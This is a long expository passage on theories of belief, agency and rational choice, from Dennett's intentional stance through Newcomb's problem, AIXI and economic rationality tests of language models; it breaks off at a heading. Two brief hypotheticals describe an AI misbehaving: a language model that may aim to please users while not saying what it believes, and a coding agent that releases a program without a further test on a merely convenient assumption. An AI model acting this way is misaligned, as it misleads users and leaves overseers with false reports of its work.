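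Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett objects that this understates how much rival interpretations can differ. Both scales give the same prediction about whether a pond will freeze, but Brown and Jones, rival interpreters of Ella, disagree about what she will do and about which of her actions fit the pattern and which are noise. In another of Dennett's examples, two people agree on everything a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says that the question of which program it is really running has no answer. If people can be like this, whether a particular choice was a mistake may have no answer either.

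Even if beliefs and goals depend on an interpreter, some interpretations are wrong. Dennett points out that nobody has ever become rich by betting on astrological patterns, and an interpretation of a person can fail to predict in the same way. An interpreter who has to invent ever stranger beliefs to explain each failed prediction has misunderstood the person.

### Bad reasoners and stored answers

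The philosopher Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that anything has beliefs and desires, in Dennett's sense, if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Stich objects that people often reason badly, and that we describe their bad reasoning in terms of beliefs. If a shopkeeper takes $20 for a $12 book and gives back $7, we naturally say he thinks that 20 minus 12 is 7, which an ideally rational shopkeeper would not think.

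Dennett can treat a slip like the shopkeeper's as noise in a mostly rational pattern. But many errors, such as framing effects, are predictable, and an interpreter who treats them as noise is ignoring a second pattern. Lewis's principle of charity accounts for these errors better, because under it we attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also says that his original question was too individualistic. Karl is one of many human beings, so we might identify his beliefs partly by what similar brain states do in other people. An unusually irrational man could then have beliefs because most people with brains like his are less irrational.

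According to these replies, a believer need not be ideally rational, but belief still requires a good deal of rationality. The shopkeeper seems to support this weaker claim. We can make sense of his error because he wants to be paid, knows what money is and usually subtracts correctly.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block raises a different difficulty. He defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagines a machine that can hold a conversation of some fixed length. Only finitely many such conversations are possible, so programmers could in principle write down a sensible reply to anything a person might say at any point in them. The machine would just look up the replies. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all.

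Nobody could build this machine. Even if a person could say only 1,000 different things at each of ten turns, the machine would need about 10³⁰ stored replies. An interpretationist can infer that any real system that converses so well must work in some other way. This makes good conversation strong evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't answer Block, who asks what intelligence is. Davidson could say instead that written answers never give an interpreter enough evidence. He objected that Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation, shows nothing about what the computer's words mean. To learn that, he argued, an interpreter must see which things in a shared world cause the computer's responses, and the computer must have a history of dealing with people and objects.

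Interpretationists could also accept Block's verdict and add a constraint on what goes on inside a believer. Lewis's interpreter already knows every physical fact about Karl, so the constraint would not require new information. But interpretationists would have to give up the claim that being predictable as a rational agent is enough for having beliefs.

### A thermostat in two frames

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the question from beliefs and goals to agency, which it describes as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. The paper argues that we can measure agency only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about what to count. It divides agency into four parts, each requiring a choice, and a thermostat can illustrate all four.

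An agent needs a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. We could draw the thermostat's boundary around the sensor and switch, or we could include the boiler. With the smaller boundary, the thermostat closes a circuit, and with the larger one it heats a house.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions, like a bird flapping its wings and unlike a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. Abel and colleagues say that whether something counts as the source depends on which variables we include in a causal model. If the model contains only the room's temperature and the boiler, the cold seems to turn on the heating. If we add the thermostat's setting and switch, the thermostat seems to turn it on.

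Almost anything can be said to have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill. An observer therefore needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

Finally, an agent adapts what it does to what it senses. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. This counts as adapting if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change, because the thermostat always follows the same rule.

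Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame, and they describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary. They argue for this philosophically and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of the claim to later work.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object in a footnote that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They propose a test based on how a system processes information:

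- **Class I** systems react to each input without any memory.
- **Class II** systems have internal states, so past inputs can affect the response, but their rules never change.
- **Class III** systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done.

Kagan and colleagues hold that being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for being an agent, which would exclude ordinary thermostats. But they put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, even though "bang-bang" is an engineering term for control that switches fully on or off. By their description, we should be able to work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from random error, but we can't do this with an on/off thermostat because "on" shows only that the room is below some temperature. The result of their test also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If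 a householder changes the thermostat's program after every uncomfortable night, the rule is fixed for the thermostat alone but changes for the thermostat and householder together.

### Relative but not arbitrary

A property can be relative to a frame and still be objective, so the objection from Kagan and colleagues does not establish that agency isn't objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Her velocity depends on the frame, but anyone who measures 40 relative to the ground has made a mistake. Agency could likewise be a relation between a system and a frame, and a scientist could still measure it once the frame was specified.

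However, the comparison with velocity makes Abel and colleagues' view look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, physicists have a rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, but nobody has yet supplied one for agency. Second, some parts of an agency frame are more like a definition than a point of view. Deciding whether a changed output is enough to count as adaptation is like deciding how tall a person must be to count as tall. Two people can choose different thresholds while agreeing about everyone's height. Similarly, two observers can agree about everything a thermostat does even if only one of them calls it adaptive.

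If some frames are better than others, the choice between them need not be arbitrary. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible way to choose. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter "unity condition", under which we may speak of beliefs and desires only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because a single mechanism explains every occasion on which it turns on the heating. An animal that reaches food by climbing, digging or stealing comes much closer to meeting it.

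*Dennett y el realismo fisicista* discusses Dennett's reply to Robert Nozick, which makes a similar point. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They could foresee that he will place an order by telephone. But he argues that they would be missing something real unless they also saw that the stockbroker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

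### Beliefs and goals in mathematical form

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) expresses Dennett's idea mathematically. It describes a system only by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs and actions. To attribute beliefs and a goal to the system, an interpreter describes an imaginary environment that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't observe. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of producing at least one success in that environment. The imaginary environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

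An interpreter might suppose that a thermostat's goal is to make the people in a house comfortable, and that it believes they can be comfortable only if the heating is on when it is cold and off when it is warm. But she could also suppose that it believes a single departure from its usual rule would make success permanently impossible. Its behaviour would be optimal if either belief were true.

The second kind of interpretation works for every system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so every such system is the *unique* best solution to some problem. A system that acts partly at random is never a unique best solution, because its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do just as well. But it still has a permissible interpretation, such as one in which its actions don't affect its chance of success. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor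 et al., 2025) proves these results and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

Their mathematics also shows that whether an agent seems to update its beliefs correctly can depend on the interpretation. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and can't tell whether its first step worked. There is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it has failed, in which case it needs action B. It should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing. One interpreter can say that the agent is now certain it failed, which violates Bayes' rule given what it has observed. Another can say that the agent followed Bayes' rule and gives failure a probability of 10%, but has a goal on which only the first success counts. Both interpretations are permissible and fit the same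 behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle to show that the agent's limitations matter too. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed one. He will fail if he always turns off or if he never does. If he turns off with a probability of one half at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. An observer who didn't know about his poor memory might think he was driving carelessly.

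McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which permissible interpretations are better or more natural. They suspect the answer may involve limits like the driver's. They have formalised the claim that many interpretations fit, but formalising Dennett's claim that some of them reveal real patterns would require that answer.

### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether these models have beliefs and desires into two parts: whether they represent the world internally, and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

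They answer yes to the first question. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Given only the model's internal activity, a separate program identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second part open. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, divide a large task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent believes the code has a bug and wants to fix it. But the user supplies the goal, the agent may begin each session with no memory of the last, and its training may have left it with a mix of competing tendencies. The first two points seem weak, since employees also take goals from other people,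 and someone with amnesia can still want things.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A small change in how a user asks a question can greatly change what a model does. They suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, a model that recommends an operation in one conversation and advises against it in another is not incoherent, because the two conversations involve different agents who disagree. Whether there is any incoherence to criticise then depends on whether the observer treats the model or each conversation as the agent.

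They also suggest that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may not always say what it believes. This could be true, but it needs independent evidence. An interpreter who explains every inconsistency as a lie is protecting her theory in the way Dennett warned against.

Other philosophers are more confident that language models have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever infer this directly from the models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions. Davidson would probably have wanted more evidence, because an interpreter who can only exchange text with a system has little chance to see what its words respond to in a shared world. Some language models now control robots, which partly meets this demand.

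Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for *representationalists*, who hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right role in producing behaviour, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but not inside a person. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that current methods of inspecting models are too crude to settle the matter. The labels researchers choose can affect what they find. In the Othello model, for example, searching for "my piece" and "your piece" gives very different results from searching for "black" and "white".

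Friedman and Duede add that these methods can't distinguish believing something from merely *accepting* it, or treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing the defence, without believing it. Both states can guide what she says, and both have to fit with the rest of her case. To tell them apart, we would change the evidence and the practical stakes separately, since belief should follow the evidence, whereas acceptance also varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models in the same way, by combining observations of their behaviour in many settings with internal evidence. They think researchers can do much of this work without deciding whether models have minds.

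Observing an agent in more settings can rule out many of the interpretations that people would take seriously, although the earlier results imply that more than one set of beliefs and goals will still fit its behaviour. Suppose a coding agent says that a program is safe and releases it without another test. If it would have said the same however serious a mistake might be, and would have changed its answer on seeing new evidence, that supports the interpretation that it believed the program was safe. If it treats the program as safe only when little is at stake, it may merely have accepted that claim to finish the task. An observer who thinks the agent held a well-supported belief may call the release reasonable, while one who thinks it was only accepting a convenient assumption will want to know why it did not run the test.

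## Is there a neutral measure of which way of choosing is best?

Two observers can agree about what an agent believes and wants and still disagree about how it should choose. If one way of choosing reliably gets people more of what they want than another, it seems perverse to call the less successful way more rational. The observers could then compare ways of choosing by counting who ends up with what, without looking for any further facts about what people should do, but they would first have to decide which results to compare.

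### Newcomb's problem

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what you will do, set up the opaque box, and gone away. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

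Let money stand for utility. If you take only the opaque box, she probably foresaw it, and if you take both, she probably foresaw that too. The expected values are then:

- Opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

But the opaque box is already either full or empty. If it is full, you can have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it is empty, you can have $1,000 or nothing. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both.

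Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories of how to choose in such cases. Evidential decision theorists treat an act as evidence about the world and choose the one they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. They take only the opaque box. The same approach looks worse in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. There, a simple evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because it would be a bad sign, even though giving up does nothing to protect her. (More elaborate versions of the theory avoid this result, but they also recommend taking both boxes.)

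Causal decision theorists compare what their acts would cause, and hold fixed everything their acts can't influence. They smoke if they enjoy it, because smoking doesn't cause cancer in the imaginary world. They also take both boxes, because taking a box doesn't change what is in it.

Functional decision theorists, including Yudkowsky and Soares, think of a choice as the output of a procedure, and ask what would happen if that procedure had a different output. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world both work out 6288 + 1048 correctly, both show 7336, though neither affects the other. A predictor who models your procedure is like the other calculator, so if your procedure had a different output, her prediction would probably be different too. A lesion doesn't model your procedure, so a different output wouldn't change whether you have the lesion. Functional decision theorists therefore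 take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory general method for working out what would follow if a mathematical procedure had a different output from its actual one.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box point out that they have millions while their opponents have thousands. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis, who would take both boxes, replies that he never had a choice about whether to have a million. Because "the riches were reserved for the irrational," there was no million to be had when he chose.

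Suppose that 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 99 people in each group.

| Opaque box | People who took only that box | People who took both |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99 people got $1,000,000 each | 1 person got $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 1 person got nothing | 99 people got $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxers did far better on average. But the two-boxers did better by $1,000 both among people who faced a full box and among those who faced an empty one. People can agree on every number in this table and still disagree about which group chose well.

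In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Schwarz says that who does better depends partly on how we measure success. In another blog post, he argues that comparing how well people do is relevant only if they all face the same choice. He imagines giving a dinner at which causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu, while evidential decision theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory.

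Yudkowsky and Soares would call the dinner unfair because the host rewards people for the theory they hold. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. This is a real difference, but it doesn't answer Lewis, who can say that most two-boxers never had the option of leaving with a million.

Lewis hoped to show that even his opponents must accept that a predictor can make irrational people rich, but he concluded that he couldn't. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. Her announcement makes that choice excellent news, and therefore rational by those standards, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis calls the result a standoff, because evidential decision theorists can consistently treat foreseeable riches as a sign of rationality and causal decision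 theorists can consistently deny that they are.

Others have doubted that the argument from riches can settle the debate. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* is about a single choice, but in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theorists predictably do worse than causal ones. He adds that for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases.

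### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, since a mind reader could, for example, give $1,000,000 to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They claim only that functional decision theory seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand.

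They also admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a certain functional decision theorist. The outcome would depend only on what the players do, yet that theorist would always lose.

In *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel quotes Schwarz's objection that the answer also depends on what "depends" means. On an evidential reading, evidential decision theorists will often do better. On a causal reading, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the person choosing can't control. Garfinkel also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who points out that each side believes its own choice has the higher expected utility. They disagree about how to calculate expected utility, so they can't use it to decide between their theories.

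Garfinkel makes a similar point with the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two players who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. To find out which algorithm performs best, we have to imagine a player with a different algorithm, which we can do in two ways.

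| What we change | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| Only your algorithm, when the other player cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Only your algorithm, when the other player defects | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both players' algorithms | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting wins if we imagine changing only one player, and cooperating wins if we imagine changing both. Garfinkel doesn't see what else we could do besides list several sets of imaginary changes and note which algorithm does best under each. One might argue for changing both players because they reason alike, but a causal decision theorist will say that you are choosing for yourself, so what the other player would do if both of you were different is irrelevant.

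The time from which we measure success also matters. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by MacAskill, describes two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs only once in 10²⁴ cases, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. MacAskill says that functional decision theorists have to take the left box, because if their decision procedure chose it, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and not put a bomb there.

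Judged before the prediction is made, this is a good policy, because it saves $100 in exchange for a one-in-10²⁴ risk of death, which is worth it unless dying is as bad as losing $10²⁶. But at the moment of choice, following it means burning to death to save $100. MacAskill thinks that when you are certain of each option's outcome, you should take the best one. Most people will probably agree with him about the bomb, but a defender of the policy can reply that almost nobody who follows it will ever see one.

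Another argument by Yudkowsky and Soares avoids comparing people in different situations. Death has perfectly predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for you there. For $1, you can buy a coin whose toss even Death cannot predict, giving you a 50% chance of escaping. A causal decision theorist turns it down. She treats Death's location as already fixed, so one of the two cities always seems to offer her at least an even chance without the coin. Yet she also believes she will certainly die if she doesn't buy it. She can answer that refusing the coin is only evidence that she will die. This answer is consistent with her theory, but it is harder to accept than in Newcomb's problem, because she is turning down what she herself regards as her only chance of survival.

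Functional decision theory has a different problem, similar to that of the woman in the café who might love or hate coffee. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if a minus sign means "positive" there, and different algorithms if it means the same as here. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which is true, and so no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm. The right choice would then depend on how someone interpreted the predictor's calculations. A good account of what makes two physical systems perform the same computation would solve this problem, but MacAskill says that most existing accounts allow a single system to count as running very many algorithms at once.

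### What to do and what to build

MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, and part of the dispute may come from confusing the two. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She would do better by following rules such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a theory of which acts are rational need not provide good instructions for choosing.

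Causal decision theorists can therefore take both boxes and still recommend building a machine that takes one. Garfinkel asks what algorithm they would give an AI system that will face many Newcomb problems and cannot modify itself. He is confident that they would not choose one that always acts rationally under their own theory. Installing a one-boxing algorithm before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, so their theory supports installing it. They would still say that the machine acts irrationally each time it leaves the $1,000 behind.

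Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfactory. They would reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses, and they think it would be strange to hide the correct textbook from a beloved daughter in case she read it and did worse. But learning other theories can also make people do worse by those theories' own standards. MacAskill notes that someone who learns that utilitarianism is true may become worse at promoting well-being, perhaps because other people start to feel used. This may be awkward for utilitarians, but it doesn't show that utilitarianism is false.

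The distinction makes the engineer's question look easier to answer, because theorists who disagree about what is rational can agree about how much money each machine would win. Garfinkel is therefore more hopeful about comparing algorithms than about finding the correct decision theory. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that research into what is "correct" will help prevent large accidents with AI. He is also puzzled that some people take part in that research while denying that there are facts about what anyone should do. He compares them to an atheist following debates about which god is the true one.

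Even so, engineers need to know what world their machine will operate in and what goals it will have. Schwarz says he would build a causal decision theorist that cares about others. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A clone who minds the other's sentence as much as her own will add the two together. The total is always ten years if she confesses, while if she stays silent it is two years if the other is also silent and ten if she isn't. She can therefore follow causal decision theory and still stay silent. A machine's success depends on its goals as well as on how it chooses, and an engineer who changes those goals also changes what counts as success.

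### Testing an agent on everything

Instead of arguing about particular cases, we could test an agent in every possible environment and take an average. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in 2007. They understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a version of the measure that can be written as:

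Intelligence(π) = sum over all environments ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

Here π is again the agent's policy. V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards usually counting for less. The weight w(ν) sets how much that environment counts. A common choice is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment.

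AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had proposed earlier, by definition gets the highest score. No computer could run it exactly, but it was meant to show what perfect rationality would look like. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", in contrast to Bayesian statistics, in which people choose their own starting probabilities.

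However, program length again depends on the choice of language or machine. The measure requires a universal machine, one that can run any program, and there are infinitely many of these. The choice matters little for prediction, because switching machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a fixed amount, a result known as an invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

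Their main proof works for any policy that a computer could follow, and "do nothing" is a simple example. In this case, one environment behaves exactly like an ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing, but never rewards it again once it does anything else. We can choose a universal machine that gives this punishing environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. While the agent does nothing, its observations are equally likely under both, so experience never changes the odds of 100 to 1. If it acts, it can expect a reward of at most 1/101. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as its expected reward from doing nothing is above 0.01, and it will never find out that acting was safe.

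An AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score almost as low as any agent can on a measure based on an ordinary machine. We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Suppose we give 99% of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most about 0.01, while agents that start with a different action score at least 0.99. We can even choose the machine so that an agent that does nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like. Leike and Hutter conclude that these intelligence scores are "entirely subjective".

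Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would let us exclude such contrived machines. We could require that our machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. This requirement also might not exclude the machine in the example, which needs only seven extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one.

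We could also drop the weights and call a policy *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This test favours no machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy passes it. Whenever two policies differ, some environment leads to the first situation in which they differ, then rewards whichever one we choose forever and the other never.

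One demanding test that doesn't depend on the machine is whether an agent's average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero over time in every environment. Some agents can pass this test, but AIXI can't. However, the test compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent can pass by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference. Passing also requires so much exploration that the agent has to try things it knows are very likely to be disastrous. Few people would call that the best way of choosing, so the test is neutral but doesn't measure which way of choosing is best.

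### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, do not look for a measure that covers everything. They begin with the problem that calculating takes time, so a perfectly rational agent, which would always maximise expected utility given its information, cannot exist outside trivial environments. Eventually working out the right answer isn't good enough, because a chess program that does so might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could instead choose the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but finding that combination is often harder than the original problem.

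They call a program *bounded optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in a given environment, by a given measure of performance. A chess program that picks a slightly worse move within its time limit can still be bounded optimal. An ideal move that no program could find in time doesn't count against it, because designers control programs rather than individual acts.

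Limits on computing can change which strategies are stable. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, players with unlimited computing power always defect in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that if both players are sufficiently simple machines, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

Bounded optimality is relative to the machine, the environment and the performance measure, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Once engineers have specified all three for a mail-sorting system, there is a fact about whether one program sorts better than another. If two engineers disagree, they can check whether they assumed different computers, expected different mail or valued speed differently. Bounded optimality is therefore more useful than the Legg–Hutter measure, whose weights depend on a machine that nobody has good reason to prefer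 over others.

It doesn't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem, though. The best program takes one box if the environment includes a predictor who reads the program before filling the box, but takes both if the environment begins with the boxes already filled. In the prisoner's dilemma, we would have to decide whether the other player is a fixed part of the environment or runs a copy of whatever program we choose. The decision theorists were divided over these same choices, but an engineer can often make them by finding out where the machine will be used.

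### Momentum or fitness?

Whether there is one best way of choosing is a separate question from whether a simple theory can describe agents that choose well. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that such a theory is possible. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness from its basic traits.

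Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, because human minds seem so messy. He was therefore sceptical of agent foundations, a field that studies idealised agents mathematically in the hope of making advanced AI safer. He did not count AIXI as evidence for the opposite view. He thought a brute-force method like AIXI was not a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, just as physics is not a simple and powerful description of biology.

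Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, was willing to compare rationality to fitness but concluded that there could be a theory of rationality too. Biologists have built a theory of evolution around fitness, including an explanation of why animals help their relatives. Another reply was that a messy brain doesn't rule out a simple theory of what brains do.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought an imprecise theory would have limited use. A programmer can write "x + y" without thinking about the circuits underneath, because each layer of a computer reliably supports the one above it. Shah doubted a theory of rationality would ever be precise enough to support several layers like this, with an advanced AI system at the top. Demski hoped learning to build agents from scratch would at least help people make rough predictions about systems built in other ways.

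Ngo has since changed his mind. He now accepts something very close to the view he was criticising, and thinks we should treat subjects such as sociology and ethics much more like physics.

His question is easy to confuse with the philosophers' question about realism, partly because his original list of "realist" ideas included both the claim that a simple theory can describe intelligence and the claim that some moral reasoning is simply correct. But the equation for momentum doesn't imply that anything *should* move at a particular speed. If researchers found an equally neat equation for how capable agents choose, and it correctly predicted that they would all take one box, Lewis could accept the equation and still say that they were all making a mistake. A philosopher might also believe that there are facts about what each person should do, but that these depend on too many considerations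 for any short theory to capture.

People who study ideal agents don't have to be realists in the philosophers' sense either. One agent-foundations researcher told Ngo that there is no true rationality or true decision theory out in the world, and that the reason to study the subject was to become less confused about what people use those words to describe.

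## What do rationality tests of language models measure?

Proofs about ideal agents don't show how any particular AI system chooses. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models choose consistently, know the rules of economics, have preferences that fit together, and make full use of their abilities. Every score depends on both what the model did and the standard the testers applied, so the same behaviour can pass one test and fail another.

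### Spending 100 points

Economists can test whether anything that spends a budget makes coherent choices. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each task the model divided 100 points between two goods at new prices. The four kinds of task paired two risky investments, money today with money in a month, money for the model with money for a stranger, and meat with tomatoes. For each kind, Chen and colleagues ran 100 sets of 25 tasks and checked every set against GARP, the rule against cycles of revealed preference.

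Depending on the kind of choice, between 81 and 95 of the 100 sets contained no violation. Passing by chance was unlikely, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random broke the rule. Chen and colleagues then changed how they presented the same budgets. In one version they wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", and in another they offered 11 ready-made combinations. The table gives the average of Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 is the best score.

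| Who chose, and how | Risk | Now or later | Self or stranger | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, original format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, reworded prices | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, 11 combinations | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

People's scores fell too, but by less. With the reworded prices, GPT barely responded to price in the two money-and-risk tasks, and when it shared money with a stranger, it tended to buy more of whichever payment was more expensive. Chen and colleagues suspect that in an unfamiliar format GPT fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

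GPT was coherent in one format and much less so in the others. But the researchers chose which format to treat as normal, and if they had started with the reworded prices, their main finding would have been that GPT was far less rational. Saying that each prompt creates a separate agent with its own preferences doesn't excuse the lower coherence, because the wording stayed the same throughout each set of 25 tasks.

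Later tests also found that the result depends on the prompt. Andrews reports that in a 2025 study by Wen, models satisfied GARP much less often when told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that assigning an age, sex or level of education made no difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the theory behind GARP was meant for a single agent facing explicit budgets, so testers must first decide what counts as the agent and as its budget.

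### One-letter investment decisions

More recent models do well on some rules of coherence and badly on others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models in June 2026, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and GPT-4o. Each model chose between investments, given only their expected returns and standard deviations (how much the returns vary), and answered with a single letter.

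All twelve models reliably preferred an investment that was better on both counts. They also ranked sets of three investments almost without cycles. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 on this, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. But when options A and B were identical, most models strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for a small Llama model.

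Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of its options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. An economist who cares only about which investment comes first would call these models nearly coherent, while one who cares about the exact odds would not. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results before scoring most of the rules. Averaging is sensible for measuring a model's preferences, but a customer who asks once will see only one order, and order bias can then decide the answer if the two investments are almost equally attractive.

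All twelve models were risk-averse, some nearly four times as much as others. No test of coherence can show which level of risk aversion is right. Buchanan and Foster retrained one model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, so a developer can choose a model's attitude to risk. They also had the models answer without reasoning first, which they compare to people's quick, intuitive judgements. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to models that reason before answering.

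### Marking answers against economic theory

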